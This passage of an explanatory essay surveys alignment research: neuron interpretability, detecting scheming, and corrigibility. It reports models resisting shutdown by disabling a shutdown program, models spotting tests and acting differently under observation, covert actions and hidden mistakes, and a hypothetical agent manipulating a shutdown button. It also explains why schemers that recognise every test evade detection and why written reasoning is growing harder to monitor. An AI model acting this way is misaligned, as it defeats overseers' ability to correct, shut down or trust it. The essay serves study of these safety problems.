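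The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They studied these features instead of the neurons.

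In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He estimates that in one large language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

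The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata accepts that different thresholds would give different percentages and says the number is only a rough guide.

A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it respond. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron responds to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate it would show two unrelated topics, but its effect in both cases is to make the word "John" more likely. Both descriptions are accurate, and the experiments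 can't settle which one a researcher should count.

### Labels that agents can write, and what they leave open

Agents can label large numbers of neurons, and researchers can grade the labels. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's paper, agents ran experiments on neurons and described them in words. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. In a second test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

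The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because the other passages were random. A label such as "Colorado" would do well on this test even if it missed half of what the neuron does. The simulation is a better test, since it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description leaves out.

Even perfect labels for single neurons might not explain a model. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity with only a 2.9% increase in the model's prediction error. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same error limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Between the smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. No person could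 read an explanation with 286,000 parts, although an agent might be able to use one.

The alternatives to neurons have problems too. Many researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activity, so that pushing the activity further in that direction strengthens the concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. This also complicates the case for neurons, because each neuron adds a fixed direction at varying strength. But Hewitt built the direction to have this property, and nobody has shown that neurons behave the same way.

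In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made of neurons need no more parts than those made of sparse autoencoder features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the shared channel that carries information between layers but not in the neurons themselves. Researchers also often talk of "circuits", groups of parts that do a job together, but CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that nobody has a consistent account of where one circuit ends and another begins.

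Researchers may not need to agree on whether the best unit of explanation is a neuron, a feature or something else if they can agree on what explanations are for. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability began partly in the hope of anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Scoring a label on ordinary text doesn't test whether it helps with that. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons, some of them chosen by a Claude agent, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An agent can work on tasks like these before researchers agree on the best unit.

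In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team says it has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. This gives the team clearer tests of success, but it doesn't settle what a complete explanation of a model would be.

### Why a test score does not settle whether a model schemes

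Researchers define scheming in slightly different ways. Bowkis and colleagues count any covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective as scheming. Carlsmith's narrower 2023 definition requires a model to behave well in training in order to gain power later. An agent that secretly steered customers towards one company's products, with no interest in power, would be a schemer only under the broader definition. Scheming is difficult to measure under either definition, because both depend on why a model behaves as it does.

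The problem resembles the one in the vault. A model with good values and a schemer that recognises every test can have identical test records, so nobody can tell from the record which one they have. Running more tests may catch a schemer that fails to recognise some of them, but not one that recognises them all, because every test then fails in the same way.

Models have been good at recognising tests for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary ones. Given one of each at random, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

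Models also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against covert action. The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert action less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

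A failed test is ambiguous too. A model might hide a mistake because it has a long-term plan, because training rewarded reports that sounded successful, or because it took the scenario for fiction, and investigators have to work out which. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

For now, the best evidence of misalignment is often what a model writes while it reasons. Bowkis and colleagues noted in May 2026 that misalignment was often easy to catch because models stated their intentions or acted in obviously deceptive ways. Written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors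 that read a model's internal activity.

Agents can help build and test monitors that detect scheming. Researchers can grade agents on whether they find a planted hidden objective, and agents have already lowered models' scores for deception and power seeking in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But researchers cannot yet test whether a monitor that catches planted schemers would also catch one that arose on its own, because they would need a confirmed natural schemer and have no agreed way to confirm one.

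### The off switch

An AI is corrigible if it accepts its developers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to remove this reason in *Corrigibility* (2015). They considered an agent that acts, sees whether people have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again, and they looked for a goal that meets five requirements:

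1. The agent shuts down if people press the button.
2. It does not try to stop them from pressing it.
3. It does not try to get the button pressed.
4. It builds the same behaviour into any new agents it creates and keeps it if it modifies itself.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for doing its job if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its job and 4 from shutting down. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 15 points instead, it has a reason to press the button itself. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had suggested adding compensation to make the two rewards equal. In the first case, the agent would get 6 extra points for shutting down, bringing that reward to 10 as well.

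This "utility indifference" can give the agent a reason to manipulate whether people press the button. Suppose the job is equally likely to succeed, for 10 points, or fail, for 0, so the agent's expected score is 5. The agent could install an alarm that makes people press the button whenever the job is about to fail. The button then stays unpressed only when the job succeeds, so the expected score given no press is 10. If the compensation matches that figure, the agent also gets 10 when people press the button. Its expected score rises from 5 to 10, even though the job is no more likely to succeed.

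Calculating the compensation differently removes this trick but not every problem. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working or to build shutdown behaviour into other agents. It would leave that behaviour out if including it took even slightly more resources. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined had been shown to meet all the requirements they had set.

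### Later attempts at a corrigible agent

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by making the agent unsure what people want. If an action is equally likely to be worth 8 points or −4 to the agent's owner, an agent that simply acts can expect 2 points. If it lets an owner who knows the value decide, it can expect 4, because the owner will block the action if it is bad. The agent therefore benefits from letting the owner control the off switch.

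The benefit of deferring disappears once the agent is confident. If it is sure that the action is worth 8 points and thinks its owner wrongly blocks good actions one time in twenty, deferring is worth only 7.6 points on average. The agent's confidence might also be misplaced, which is when correction matters most. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that mistakes in the assumptions developers build into such an agent can make it ignore a shutdown command.

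In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried to build agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter life but still do as well as possible in whichever they get. They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The reward for choosing a given lifespan shrank each time an agent chose it again, so the best policy was to choose lifespans at random and collect as many coins as possible in each. The method worked in these worlds, but it covers only shutdown, and a corrigible agent must also avoid deceiving its overseers.

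Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) covers more of the list by giving an agent five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Nayebi proved that such an agent probably stays corrigible even if it has learned the scores with small errors. But the agent still needs a truthfulness score that stays accurate when people can't check its answers, which is again the ELK problem.

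Behavioural tests of corrigibility are easier to write than definitions of it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program, in one case up to 97% of the time. An agent could look for training that lowers this figure, and a theorem prover could look for agents that satisfy a formal definition while behaving badly. Neither would show that a more capable model would accept correction when it had a real chance to refuse. No AI has yet proposed a definition of corrigibility that researchers widely accept.

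### How the problems compare

| Problem | Accepted statement | Accepted test | Agent results so far | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing measured failures, such as jailbreaks | Yes, as scores on chosen benchmarks | Yes, for the scores | Closed 26–96% of the gap and beat ideas from 28 researchers | None for the scores |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Yes | Only where correct labels exist | Recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for two researchers | A measure for tasks nobody can label |
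| Debate | Yes, for the theorems | Proof | Some open questions are ready for provers | What to do when people share an error |
| Heuristic arguments | Partly | Proof, or a contest score | Disproved one of ARC's conjectures | A definition of "mechanistic" |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Only if people and the model share concepts | Only for planted secrets | Guessed some planted secrets | A way to recognise the right translation between different concepts |
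| Interpretability | No | For labels and some practical uses | Labelled neurons well enough to predict when they respond | An agreed unit and a standard for a complete explanation |
| Detecting scheming | Roughly | Only for planted schemers | Lowered deception scores and helped with audits | Evidence that separates good values from good behaviour under observation |
| Corrigibility | A list of requirements | Only in simple settings | No widely accepted definition | A goal that meets all the requirements in a capable agent |

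### Whether "needs new concepts" means "not yet tried"

The last column may be too pessimistic. Few people have worked on most of these problems, and a problem can seem to need a new idea before anyone has done the ordinary work. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even some of the simplest approaches to ELK had not been thoroughly explored. They saw little reason yet to think researchers were stuck.

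Interpretability provides the best example for this view. For several years, superposition seemed to show that researchers needed new units before they could understand a network. Cammarata says that the last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99–100% of them easy to interpret without a larger model or more data. If that is right, the field largely needed better engineering and tools rather than a new concept. Agents make this kind of work much easier, so some other entries in the column could disappear in the same way.

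ELK fits this view less well. The early proposals in the builder's game differed a lot, but the first three all failed because some improved version of the human simulator could still match the labels. More proposals of the same type are therefore unlikely to help, and Friedl and colleagues' theorem suggests why collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't guarantee a better result. A type of method that few people have tried, such as training that uses a model's internal activity, could still provide a solution.

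The evidence on corrigibility is too limited to favour either view. A laboratory could have agents write thousands of new definitions, but that would help only if someone could tell which ones succeeded. Cammarata could check a result by retraining a network and looking at its neurons again, whereas a new definition of corrigibility may look sound until somebody thinks of a counterexample, such as an agent that installs an alarm. Whether more labour is enough may therefore depend on whether agents learn to find such counterexamples themselves.
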